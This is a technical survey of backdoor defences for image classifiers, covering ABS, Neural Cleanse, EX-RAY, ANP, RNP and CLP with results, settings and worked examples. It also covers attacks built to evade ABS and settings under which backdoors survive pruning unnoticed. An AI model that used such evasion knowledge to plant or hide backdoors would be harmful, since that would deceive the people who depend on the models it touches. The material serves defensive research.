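ABS builds each pattern on 30% of the supplied images and tests it on the rest. The share of those test images that receive the target label is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR). With one image for each of ten labels, REASR is coarse, because each test image changes it by at least ten percentage points.

To reach a final verdict, ABS also computes REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons, to see how easily a pattern built on any neuron can fool this network. If a candidate's REASR is an outlier compared with theirs, ABS judges the network backdoored. Liu and colleagues publish the raw REASR scores instead of these verdicts because the verdicts depend on further settings, so their paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the complete procedure.

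They scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They had trained 170 of the backdoored networks themselves, using five patches, two faint whole-image perturbations and the two filters as triggers. The other seven came from earlier papers. REASR was at least 90% for every reported combination of network and trigger except a road-sign detector with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, which scored 77%.

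Clean networks can also have a high REASR. Among 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks of each architecture, the highest score was 80% for NiN, 80% for VGG and 60% for each of two ResNets. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the highest clean scores ranged from 33% to 65%. For NiN on CIFAR-10, the highest clean score was only ten points below the lowest backdoored one. Liu and colleagues note that only two of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80% and most stayed below 65%. The gap between clean and backdoored networks was much wider on ImageNet, faces, ages and road-sign detection, but they had only one clean network for each.

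Measurements on the backdoored NiN networks also show confounding. The rebuilt patterns increased the compromised neurons' activations by about 102 times their original value, compared with 7.6 times for the rejected candidates. The highest label score rose from 10 to 113 for the compromised neurons and from 9 to 18 for the rejected candidates.

Liu and colleagues also tried ABS without any clean images, using artificial ones they generated from the network instead. REASR fell below 80% for three of 23 backdoored NiN networks. They don't claim that this approach would work in general.

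### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scanner that ABS was designed to outperform. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target. The search isn't guided by the network's inner neurons, so it can settle on a natural feature of a class instead of the trigger. On a VGG network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, Liu and colleagues found that it recovered something like the rectangle in 60% of runs and something like a wing in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point.

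They ran it five times on each network and averaged the results. The pixel triggers in the table include both patches and perturbations.

| Networks and triggers | ABS, mean REASR | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel triggers | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10, filters | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| GTSRB, pixel triggers | 98–100% | 0–33% | 60–100% |
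| GTSRB, filters | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

Liu and colleagues label all these figures detection rates, but the ABS column is an average of REASR scores, so 98% means that the rebuilt triggers fooled the networks on 98% of the test images. The Neural Cleanse columns give the share of backdoored networks for which it identified the right target label. A detection rate for ABS would need a cut-off, applied equally to the clean networks that scored 80%. The difference between the methods is so large that ABS would probably still do better with one image per label, but the table doesn't show by how much.

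The choice of trigger also favoured ABS. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, and Neural Cleanse starts to fail at about that size. On a VGG network, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger of up to 4%, 40% of those at 6%, and none that were larger. Its success also depends heavily on data, and for 6% triggers on CIFAR-10 it fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with ten. Liu and colleagues changed its settings and raised its detection rate for pixel triggers on VGG to 60% with one image per label, but it then judged only 72% of clean networks correctly.

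ABS was also faster than Neural Cleanse, though the margin varied widely. Its scans took between 115 seconds, for NiN on CIFAR-10, and 18,300 seconds (about five hours), for a VGG network that recognises 2,622 faces. Neural Cleanse had not finished the face network after 96 hours. It searches label by label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. For ResNet110 on the 43 traffic signs, it took 50,400 seconds, compared with 1,580 for ABS. For the same architecture on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, Neural Cleanse took 1,370 seconds and ABS 1,270. ABS's running time depends mainly on the number of neurons, and stimulation accounted for 18,000 of the 18,300 seconds on the face network.

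### Thirty networks from a public collection

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from the Caffe model zoo, a public collection. Fifteen estimated a person's age group and fifteen their gender. Nobody knew whether any of them had a backdoor.

One age network stood out because a small pattern made it assign 88% of 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32, while the other 14 age networks scored between 11% and 57%. Its accuracy was also slightly lower, at 71.2% against an average of 75.3%. Liu and colleagues call it suspicious, or at least faulty. One gender network reached 86% with the label "female", but this is weak evidence because its peers scored between 55% and 83%, and high scores are easier to reach with only two labels.

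We can't count either result as a detection without knowing how these networks were trained. As the scan shows, ABS gives an inspector a pattern that works and a reason to investigate.

### False alarms

The scores of 80% on clean CIFAR-10 networks came from the antler-like patterns, which work as triggers although no attacker planted them. Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether a rebuilt pattern also appears in clean images of the target class, but left this for later work.

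The problem grew in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams had to pick out the backdoored networks from large mixed collections. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested ABS on the competition's training collections from rounds two to four. Most of the pictures showed artificial traffic signs, and some classes differed only in a small symbol at the centre. In one clean network, two classes were both blue octagons, so a small patch imitating the other sign's symbol was enough to change the label.

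Injected polygon triggers in the second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so ABS misses the larger ones if the mask limit is low. With the limit raised to 3,200 pixels, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. A limit that high also lets in natural patterns, so no setting solves both problems.

EX-RAY is an additional test that runs after ABS has rebuilt a trigger. It asks whether the trigger uses the same channels that the network already needs to tell the two classes apart. Suppose the trigger turns images of a victim class $V$ into a target class $T$. EX-RAY takes clean images of both classes, looks at a late layer, and searches for the smallest set of channels whose values can be swapped between the two so that the predicted labels swap as well. The result is a mask $M_1$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each channel. A second search compares images of $V$ with and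 without the rebuilt trigger and gives $M_2$. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \tau \cdot \min\Big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if $M_1$ marks channels 3, 5, 8 and 9 and $M_2$ marks channels 3, 5 and 12, they share two channels and the smaller mask has three. The trigger counts as natural for any $\tau$ below two thirds. Because the search is partly random, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job, swapping the labels on more than 80% of the images.

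The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a picture's label either by adding features of $T$ or by suppressing features of $V$. A one-way search would miss one of these cases.

The table gives results for ABS alone and for ABS followed by EX-RAY. Liu, Shen and colleagues set the mask limit high so that ABS would miss few backdoors, leaving EX-RAY to remove the many false alarms this produced.

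| Round and trigger type | Clean networks flagged, ABS | Clean networks flagged, with EX-RAY | Backdoors found, ABS | Backdoors found, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
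| 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

ABS alone flagged 39% to 75% of the clean networks as backdoored. It did worst in the fourth round, when the organisers supplied only two to five clean images per class. With so few images, it is easy to find a meaningless pattern that fools the network on all of them. EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also cleared 15% to 30% of the backdoored networks that ABS had caught. In one of these, the victim and target signs had different border colours, one red and the other white, and the injected trigger happened to be a red polygon.

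*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports AUROC on the hidden test networks that the competition's organisers used to score entries. AUROC is the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. ABS alone scored 0.736, 0.822 and 0.549 in the three rounds, and ABS with EX-RAY scored about 0.90 in each. The paper's supplement also tests attacks that ABS was not designed for. On CIFAR-10, ABS with EX-RAY classified 82.5% of networks correctly for WaNet and 87.5% for input-aware backdoors.

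Repair also depends on whether a trigger is natural or injected. Liu, Shen and colleagues took five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and retrained them to ignore the triggers that the scanner had rebuilt. After retraining, the scanner needed a pattern of 97 pixels instead of 19 to fool the backdoored networks, and their accuracy fell by one point. For the clean networks, the pattern grew only from about 26 to 60 pixels, and accuracy fell by almost three points. A natural weakness is harder to remove because it reflects a real similarity between classes. But an attacker could exploit a natural trigger just like an injected one, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI.

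### The competition version

Liu, the first author of the ABS paper, published code that includes a version for TrojAI with a changed loss. While rebuilding a trigger, this version directly raises the target label's score as well as the candidate neuron's activation. This should make it easier to find a pattern that works, but it weakens the link between pattern and neuron, because the pattern may reach the target label through other channels. An inspector who uses this version to locate channels should therefore check a suspect by pruning it, and not rely on a high REASR alone.

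The TrojAI scans also dropped the requirement that a trigger work on every class and looked for patterns that turn one victim class into one target class. On average, ABS took 337 seconds per network and rebuilt 8.5 triggers. EX-RAY added 95 seconds.

The version for ordinary use reports the highest REASR it finds and saves any trigger whose REASR is above 80%. It comes with 10 or 50 CIFAR-10 images, and Liu says more images make the results more stable. It works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures, so using it on another network means editing the code.

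Scanning time became the main obstacle later in the competition. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm, a later scanner that focuses on whichever label looks most promising so far, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. In a round with object detectors, teams had ten minutes per network, while scanners such as ABS took 50 hours on average. Even so, Reese and colleagues consider rebuilding the trigger arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for the larger networks.

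### What ABS assumes, and attacks built against it

ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score, that each target label has a single trigger, and that the trigger works on any input.

The scoring step depends on the last condition, because the smallest lift over all images is meaningless if the trigger works only on some of them. Liu and colleagues tested ABS without this condition by giving a ResNet ten triggers, each of which moved one class to the next. They supplied five extra images per label, since a trigger could no longer be tested on images of other classes. ABS found nine of the ten triggers and missed the one that turned horses into ships. But on a clean network, the label "deer" reached a REASR of 100%. A pattern that has to fool the network on only one class is much easier to find, so ABS raises more false alarms in this setting. An attacker might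 also accept a trigger that works on, say, 80% of inputs, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

ABS stimulates one neuron at a time as much to limit computation as for accuracy. Stimulating several together would need little change to the code, but the number of combinations grows very fast. A ResNet-18 with 4,810 channels has about 11.6 million pairs. On 15 NiN networks with patch triggers, where one neuron was enough, Liu and colleagues also rebuilt each trigger from all the compromised neurons at once, and the results looked no better.

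Liu and colleagues also designed three attacks with knowledge of ABS, all meant to keep any single neuron from standing out. They strengthened each attack until it reached its goal or the network lost more than three points of clean accuracy. ASR stayed at 100% throughout. ABS still detected all of these networks, but it had to rebuild triggers for the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where trigger rebuilding normally takes about 1,000 seconds, that would take over an hour. Testing four times as many candidates also gives a clean network more chances to produce a natural trigger, and they do not report how clean networks scored in that setting.

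The result has not held up against attacks designed by others. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to detect backdoors that had been made harder to find, in networks trained on four image datasets. ABS had an AUROC of 0.629 and Neural Cleanse 0.737, the reverse of their order in Liu and colleagues' tests. ABS named the correct target label in 41.6% of backdoored networks, and Neural Cleanse in 55.7%. In the final round, which used even more evasive backdoors, ABS had an AUROC of 0.490, no better than guessing. The best entries scored 1.00 on the same networks, so the backdoors that ABS missed were detectable.

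## Running ANP: perturbing channels and learning which to prune

ABS stimulates one neuron at a time and looks for a label that neuron can force. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) changes every channel at once, each by a limited percentage, and searches for the combination of changes that most harms the network's predictions on clean images. It then learns which channels to remove so that such changes do less harm. ANP doesn't reconstruct a trigger or need to know the target label.

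### Backdoor behaviour without a trigger

Wu and Wang began with three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an input-aware backdoor. Both backdoors used "plane" as the target label. Wu and Wang multiplied the weights of each channel by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, with a separate $\delta$ and $\xi$ for every channel. They kept both numbers between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 0.4 allows changes of up to 40% in either direction. They then used gradient ascent on clean images to find values within the budget that raised the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. They call the result an adversarial neuron perturbation.

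All three networks made more mistakes as the budget grew, and the backdoored ones made more than the clean one at the same budget. The backdoored networks labelled most of the misclassified images "plane", although none contained a trigger. In the clean network, the perturbation pushed images towards a label that nobody had targeted, such as "cat".

The sensitivity to perturbation comes from the backdoor and not from the class sizes, at least in this architecture and dataset. BadNets poisoning had made "plane" the most common label in the training set, so a perturbed network might have defaulted to it. To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on an equally unbalanced set, using extra genuine planes in place of the poisoned images. Under perturbation, its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted "plane" much less often than the BadNets network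 did. They also tested a network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced. It made more errors than the clean networks, and most of its errors were predictions of the target label.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, later used adversarial neuron noise to detect backdoors instead of pruning them.

### Switching on a dormant channel

Wu and Wang attribute the effect to dormant backdoor channels. A modest change to such a channel's parameters can push its output above zero on clean images, and the later layers then respond as if the trigger were present.

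A single channel with invented numbers shows how. In a network with batch normalisation, the channel's output is its normalised input times the scale $\gamma$, plus the shift $\beta$, passed through ReLU. Suppose that a clean image gives a normalised input of 0.5, and that $\gamma = 1.0$ and $\beta = -0.6$. The sum is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so ReLU outputs 0. Now raise the scale by 40% and shrink the shift by 40%:

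$$1.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = 0.7 - 0.36 = 0.34.$$

The channel is now active on an image without a trigger. If the later layers associate activity in this channel with "plane", the score for "plane" rises.

With a budget of $\epsilon$, the sum can reach at most $-0.1 + 1.1\epsilon$, so any budget above about 9% can switch this channel on. If the shift were $-3$, the same image would need a budget above 71%. ANP can therefore expose a dormant channel only if some clean images bring it fairly close to zero. A channel far below zero on every clean image would stay off at a budget of 0.4 and look harmless.

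### The objective

ANP gives each channel a mask $m$, a number that multiplies the channel's weights. A mask of 1 leaves the channel alone and a mask of 0 prunes it. Trying every combination of ones and zeros is impossible, since ResNet-18's 4,810 channels allow $2^{4810}$ of them, so ANP lets the masks take any value between 0 and 1 and rounds them at the end. It solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

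Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $n$ is the number of channels, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a channel's weights by the value assigned to that channel. $L$ is the classification loss on the defender's clean images.

The first term, the loss of the masked network with no perturbation, keeps the network accurate. The second, the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, penalises masks that leave sensitive channels in place. The trade-off coefficient $\alpha$ sets their relative importance. At Wu and Wang's value of 0.2, the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the clean loss. ANP learns only the masks and leaves the weights and biases unchanged.

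With a learning rate of 0.2, each update subtracts 0.2 times the slope of the combined loss from the mask. The slope is how fast the loss rises as the mask rises. The table gives invented slopes for three channels.

| Channel | Slope of clean loss | Slope of perturbed loss | Combined slope, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Mask after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backdoor channel | 0 | +0.5 | +0.40 | 0.92 |
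| Useful, stable channel | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.36 | 1 (capped) |
| Useful but sensitive channel | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.12 | 0.976 |

The backdoor channel contributes nothing on clean images, so the first term doesn't protect it and its mask falls quickly. The sensitive channel's mask also falls, even though the network needs that channel, which is how ANP can damage clean accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sensitive channel's combined slope would be $-0.15$ and its mask would stay at 1.

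A mask can silence a perturbed channel without reaching zero itself. In the dormant channel above, the perturbed output with mask $m$ is $0.5(m+0.4) - 0.36$, which falls to zero at $m = 0.32$. Below that value, this image no longer lowers the mask, though images with a higher normalised input may. ANP therefore needs a cut-off above zero to decide which channels to prune.

### The algorithm, step by step

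1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, and draw a random starting value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for every $\delta$ and $\xi$.
3. Compute the gradient of the perturbed loss with respect to every $\delta$ and $\xi$. Move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, using only the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has left the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
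5. Compute the combined loss with these perturbations, move the masks down its gradient, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a new batch and a new random start.
7. At the end, prune every channel whose mask is at or below a threshold, and restore the other masks to 1.

With a budget of 0.4, a $\delta$ that starts at $-0.1$ and has a positive gradient moves to 0.3. One that starts at 0.25 moves to 0.65, and step 4 clips it to 0.4. The single step is therefore a rough search, and many perturbations end up short of the limit.

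The random start matters because a dormant channel has no gradient, which also lets such channels survive retraining. Without a gradient, the search has no way to find the worse direction until a random start switches the channel on. For the example image, about 30% of random starts switch it on at a budget of 0.4, but only about 0.4% do at a budget of 0.1. A real channel has more chances, since a batch contains many images and a feature map has many positions, but a small budget with a single step will still miss some channels. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, list the fresh random draw among the details that mattered in their own implementation of ANP.

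Wu and Wang's printed algorithm has an error that would break this step. Line 8 clips $\delta$ to the budget, and line 9 should do the same for $\xi$, but it assigns the clipped $\delta$ to $\xi$ instead. Code that copies line 9 literally will scale each channel's weights and bias by the same factor. In the example, a factor of 1.4 turns $-0.1$ into $-0.14$, so the channel stays off. The same happens with any budget below 100%, because the factor stays positive and the number therefore stays negative.

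Wu and Wang's code has three scripts. The first trains a backdoored network, the second learns the masks and writes them to a text file, and the third prunes the network using that file. A defender who already has a suspect network needs only the last two, and can try several thresholds without learning the masks again. The example commands for those two scripts take a file containing the trigger, which a defender doesn't have, so running them may require editing the code.

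### Why ANP perturbs the scale and shift

The objective above applies the masks and perturbations to the weights and bias. Batch normalisation cancels rescaling from either one when it uses the statistics of the current batch. For example, a mask of 0.5 on the filter's weights would leave the normalised output unchanged.

The gradients disappear too. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) shows that, for such a channel, the products of each incoming weight and its gradient sum to zero. That sum is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\delta$, so the search for a harmful perturbation would have no gradient to follow. A defender who made this mistake would see the masks stay close to 1.

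Wu and Wang therefore apply both the masks and the perturbations to the scale and shift parameters that follow the normalisation. In the reference implementation, the mask multiplies only the scale, and Xu and colleagues also found that this detail matters. A pruned channel then outputs a constant, its shift passed through ReLU, which is $\max(0, -0.6) = 0$ in the example.

### Settings and results on CIFAR-10

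Wu and Wang trained the backdoored networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and took the defender's images from the other 10%. Their standard setup uses 500 clean images, a budget of 0.4, $\alpha = 0.2$, and 2,000 iterations with batches of 128 images. The masks have a learning rate of 0.2 and a momentum of 0.9, and ANP prunes channels whose mask ends up below 0.2. Four batches cover the 500 images, so ANP goes through them about 500 times, with random crops and horizontal flips. Wu and Wang used these settings for all six backdoors and averaged the results over five runs.

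| Backdoor | ACC before | ACC after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73% | 90.20% | 99.97% | 0.45% |
| Blend | 94.82% | 93.44% | 100.00% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 93.89% | 92.62% | 98.49% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.10% | 92.79% | 92.88% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label (CLB) | 93.78% | 92.67% | 99.94% | 3.98% |
| SIG | 93.64% | 93.40% | 94.26% | 0.28% |

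On average, ASR fell by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47, but the accuracy loss varied widely. The BadNets network lost 3.53 points, more than twice as much as any other, although its small fixed patch is the simplest trigger of the six. The SIG network lost only 0.24.

The number of clean images mainly affects accuracy. With 5,000 images, accuracy fell by less than one point for every backdoor. With 50, it fell by 4.1 to 8.4 points, while average ASR stayed below 3% for five of the six backdoors. Wu and Wang write that ANP always brings ASR below 5% even with 50 images, but their table lists 5.70% for Blend, with a standard deviation of 8.87 over five runs, so ASR must have stayed above 10% in at least one run.

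More data didn't always remove more of the backdoor. For BadNets, ASR after the repair was 0.45% with 500 images and 3.34% with 5,000, at the same settings.

### The budget and the number of steps

Wu and Wang also tried more than one gradient step per perturbation, on the Blend network with 500 clean images. The extra steps exposed the backdoor better at a small perturbation budget but worse at a large one, even though more steps find a more harmful perturbation.

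| Budget | Steps | Channels pruned | ASR | ACC | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% | 240 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% | 359 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% | 552 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% | 944 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% | 242 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% | 357 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% | 557 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% | 950 |

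At a perturbation budget of 0.1, one step was too weak to separate backdoor channels from harmless ones, and increasing to ten steps reduced ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. At a budget of 0.4, the same increase raised ASR from 0.46% to 31.34%. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a strong search with a large budget makes too many channels look sensitive, so ANP can no longer pick out the ones that carry the backdoor.

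This may be partly because the objective adds the perturbation $\delta$ to the mask instead of multiplying the two, so a channel with a mask of 0 can still pass on up to 40% of its signal in the perturbed network. Lowering a backdoor channel's mask then doesn't fully remove the damage, and the optimisation can reduce the loss further by lowering the masks of other channels as well.

A defender would see the number of pruned channels and a rough estimate of accuracy but not the ASR. After the run with a budget of 0.4 and ten steps, almost a third of triggered images still went to the target label, but that run would look like the best repair in the table because it pruned the most channels and kept the highest accuracy. The weakest run, with a budget of 0.1 and one step, had 93.62% accuracy and the most successful had 93.44%, a difference too small to detect on 500 images. The only visible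 warning in the weakest run is that it pruned fewer channels than the others, and a defender who ran ANP once would have nothing to compare it with.

Wu and Wang recommend one step with a slightly larger budget, partly because ten steps take about four times as long.

### Other settings, and what their failures look like

**The trade-off coefficient.** In the BadNets network, with a budget of 0.4, ASR stayed below 4% for $\alpha$ up to 0.6, and clean accuracy stayed at or above 90% for $\alpha$ of at least 0.1. The defender will notice the loss of accuracy if $\alpha$ is too low, but accuracy looks excellent if $\alpha$ is too high, even though the backdoor survives. At $\alpha = 1$, which removes the perturbations, no mask came close to zero, so a threshold of 0.2 would prune nothing. The clearest sign that $\alpha$ is too high is a mask file without low values.

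With one step and $\alpha = 0.2$, a perturbation budget of 0.2 left the BadNets network with an ASR of 7.45%, and Wu and Wang consider ANP stable between 0.2 and 0.7. Above that range, the optimisation converges poorly and prunes channels that the network needs, so clean accuracy drops sharply. The safe range also depends on the architecture. For MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, the optimisation failed to converge at 0.4, so they used 0.2. The defender can detect these failures without a trigger, because the combined loss doesn't settle and the pruned network misclassifies ordinary images.

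**The number of iterations.** After only 20 iterations on the BadNets network, pruning the 4% of channels with the smallest masks reduced ASR to 6.28%, with an accuracy of 86.65%. Pruning more channels reduced ASR further at first, but ASR rose again once more than 10% were pruned. Wu and Wang attribute this to masks that had not yet separated backdoored from benign channels. A defender without the trigger would not see this rise. It disappeared after 100 iterations, which gave results similar to 2,000 as long as ANP pruned less than 8% of the channels.

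The long run had to prune about one percentage point more channels to reach a low ASR. Wu and Wang suspect that some channels are sensitive for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and that the masks of these channels fall only late in the optimisation.

Wu and Wang compared two rules for deciding how many channels to prune. One prunes a fixed fraction of channels, and the other prunes every channel whose mask value falls below a threshold. They tested both on BadNets versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. No single fraction suited all four networks. ResNet-18 had a low ASR only after losing 5% of its channels, while MobileNet-V2 lost much of its accuracy beyond 5%. A fraction chosen for one network could therefore leave the backdoor in another, with no visible sign, or greatly reduce its accuracy. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four architectures, so ANP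 uses a threshold.

Even so, the threshold doesn't work in every setup. In their own runs, Xu and colleagues pruned as many channels as they could while losing at most two points of accuracy, and ANP removed the backdoor in only 3 of 14 networks. Forcing it to prune 20% of the channels removed the backdoor in 5 of 8 but destroyed two of the networks.

Wu and Wang suggest that a defender tune the settings on a known attack and reuse them on the suspect network. In their tests, ASR responded to $\alpha$ in much the same way for BadNets, Blend and CLB, so a value chosen on one worked on the others. This is reasonable if the defender can train a comparable network and plant a backdoor in it, but that isn't easy with 500 images of a private dataset. Settings tuned on one architecture may also fail on another, as the choice of budget for MobileNet-V2 shows.

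### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, also learn a mask for each channel from clean images, but they expose the backdoor in a different way. Their method, RNP, has three stages:

1. Unlearning. RNP trains the network backwards on the clean images, changing all the weights to increase the loss, until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10). This mostly destroys what the network knows about clean images and leaves the backdoor largely intact.
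2. Recovery. RNP freezes the damaged weights and learns one mask per filter, between 0 and 1, to reduce the loss on the same images.
3. Pruning. RNP removes the filters with low masks from the original network, not from the damaged one.

Recovery has to be coarser than unlearning, because if RNP could adjust every weight again, it would undo the damage and the masks would not help identify the backdoor filters. Li and colleagues think that recovery repurposes the backdoor filters to make up for the lost clean features, which lowers those filters' masks. A simpler possible explanation is that the unlearned network tends to assign every image to the target label, and recovery can only turn filters down because a mask can't exceed 1. Turning down the filters that push towards the target label is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss.

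Both stages are necessary. On the BadNets network, learning masks without unlearning first left ASR at 100%, while pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 40.5%. The full method removed 41 channels, cut ASR from 100% to 0.20% and lowered accuracy from 93.40% to 92.22%. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, average ASR fell from 96.34% to 5.03% and average accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%.

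RNP's results also depend on its threshold and can change abruptly with it. For BadNets, a threshold of 0.65 pruned 23 channels and left ASR at 81%, while 0.70 pruned 41 channels and left ASR at 0.2%. Accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the two. Li and colleagues raise the threshold until accuracy has dropped by about two points, which in this case is enough to suppress the backdoor.

The unlearned network gives the defender a guess at the target label, which ANP does not. Li and colleagues report that this guess was correct every time for ten attacks. However, they ran this test on backdoored networks, and a clean network unlearned the same way might also end up predicting one label, so the guess is not evidence that a backdoor exists.

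RNP sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. For the input-aware and clean-label attacks, increasing the clean data to 5,000 images lowered accuracy from nearly 90% to less than 30%, perhaps because longer unlearning on more data led RNP to prune clean channels. Accuracy also fell when the attacker had poisoned few images. With 250 of 50,000 images poisoned, RNP removed the BadNets backdoor but left accuracy at 56.32%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.29%. On EfficientNet-B0, another lightweight architecture, accuracy fell from 76.74% to 65.62%. Li and colleagues suspect that such networks have too few spare channels for the backdoor to separate from the rest.

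## Running CLP: ranking channels by a bound computed from the weights

Unlike ANP and RNP, Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) needs no clean images to find sensitive channels. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that if a small trigger can flip the network's prediction, some channels must react strongly to small changes in their input. How strongly a channel can react depends on its weights, which the defender has, so CLP computes a score for each channel from the weights and prunes the channels that score unusually high for their layer.

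### From a function's steepness to a channel's bound

A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The smallest $L$ that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For $g(x) = 3x+5$ it is 3, since the 5 cancels when we subtract one output from the other. For ReLU it is 1, since ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

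For a linear layer $Wx+b$, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix,

$$\|W\| = \max_{z\neq 0}\frac{\|Wz\|_2}{\|z\|_2},$$

also known as its largest singular value. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and triples the second has a spectral norm of 3. If the matrix has only one row, the spectral norm is the row's ordinary length. The row $(3, 4)$ has length 5, and an input step of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, changes the output by $3\times0.6 + 4\times0.8 = 5$.

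When functions follow one another, their constants multiply at most. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2 and the next by a factor of 3, the two together can stretch it by no more than 6. The part of a network that leads from the image to channel $k$ of layer $l$ is a chain of linear layers and ReLUs that ends with the channel's own weights $w_k^{(l)}$, so

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|W^{(i)}\| .$$

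The right-hand side is the channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC). It is the channel's own norm times the norms of all the earlier layers.

A channel's bound is its own norm times $P$, the product of earlier norms, which is the same for every channel in a layer. If the channels' own norms have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, their bounds have mean $P\mu$ and standard deviation $Ps$. A channel's bound then exceeds $P\mu + uPs$ exactly when its own norm exceeds $\mu + us$, so CLP never computes $P$. $P$ differs between layers and doesn't cancel when comparing across them, so CLP compares a channel only with others in its layer.

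ResNet-18, which Zheng and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has shortcuts that add the input of one layer to the output of a later one, so its layers don't form a simple chain. The shortcuts change the shared factor, but it still cancels because all the channels in a layer receive the same input.

The bound can be much larger than a channel's true sensitivity to the input, though. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number, $a$, by 10 and leaves another, $b$, unchanged. In the second layer, channel A takes only $a$ as input and channel B takes only $b$, each with a weight of 1. Both channels have a bound of 10, because the bound is computed as if every channel received the most strongly magnified signal from the layers before it. But B's output can change by only 1 for each unit of change in the input. CLP's score measures how much a channel can amplify what it receives, so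 A and B get the same score.

The bound also ignores the bias, so a dormant channel that stays far below zero on every clean image gets the same score as if it were active. This helps CLP find such channels, which ANP's perturbations might not activate.

### The procedure

CLP goes through the convolutional layers one at a time.

1. Merge each filter with its batch normalisation by multiplying the filter's weights by $\gamma/\sigma$, the trained scale divided by the stored standard deviation.
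2. Reshape each channel's merged kernel into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position. A 3×3 filter that spans 64 input channels becomes a 64×9 matrix.
3. Compute the spectral norm of that matrix. This is the channel's score.
4. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $K$ scores in the layer.
5. Prune every channel whose score is above $\mu + us$.

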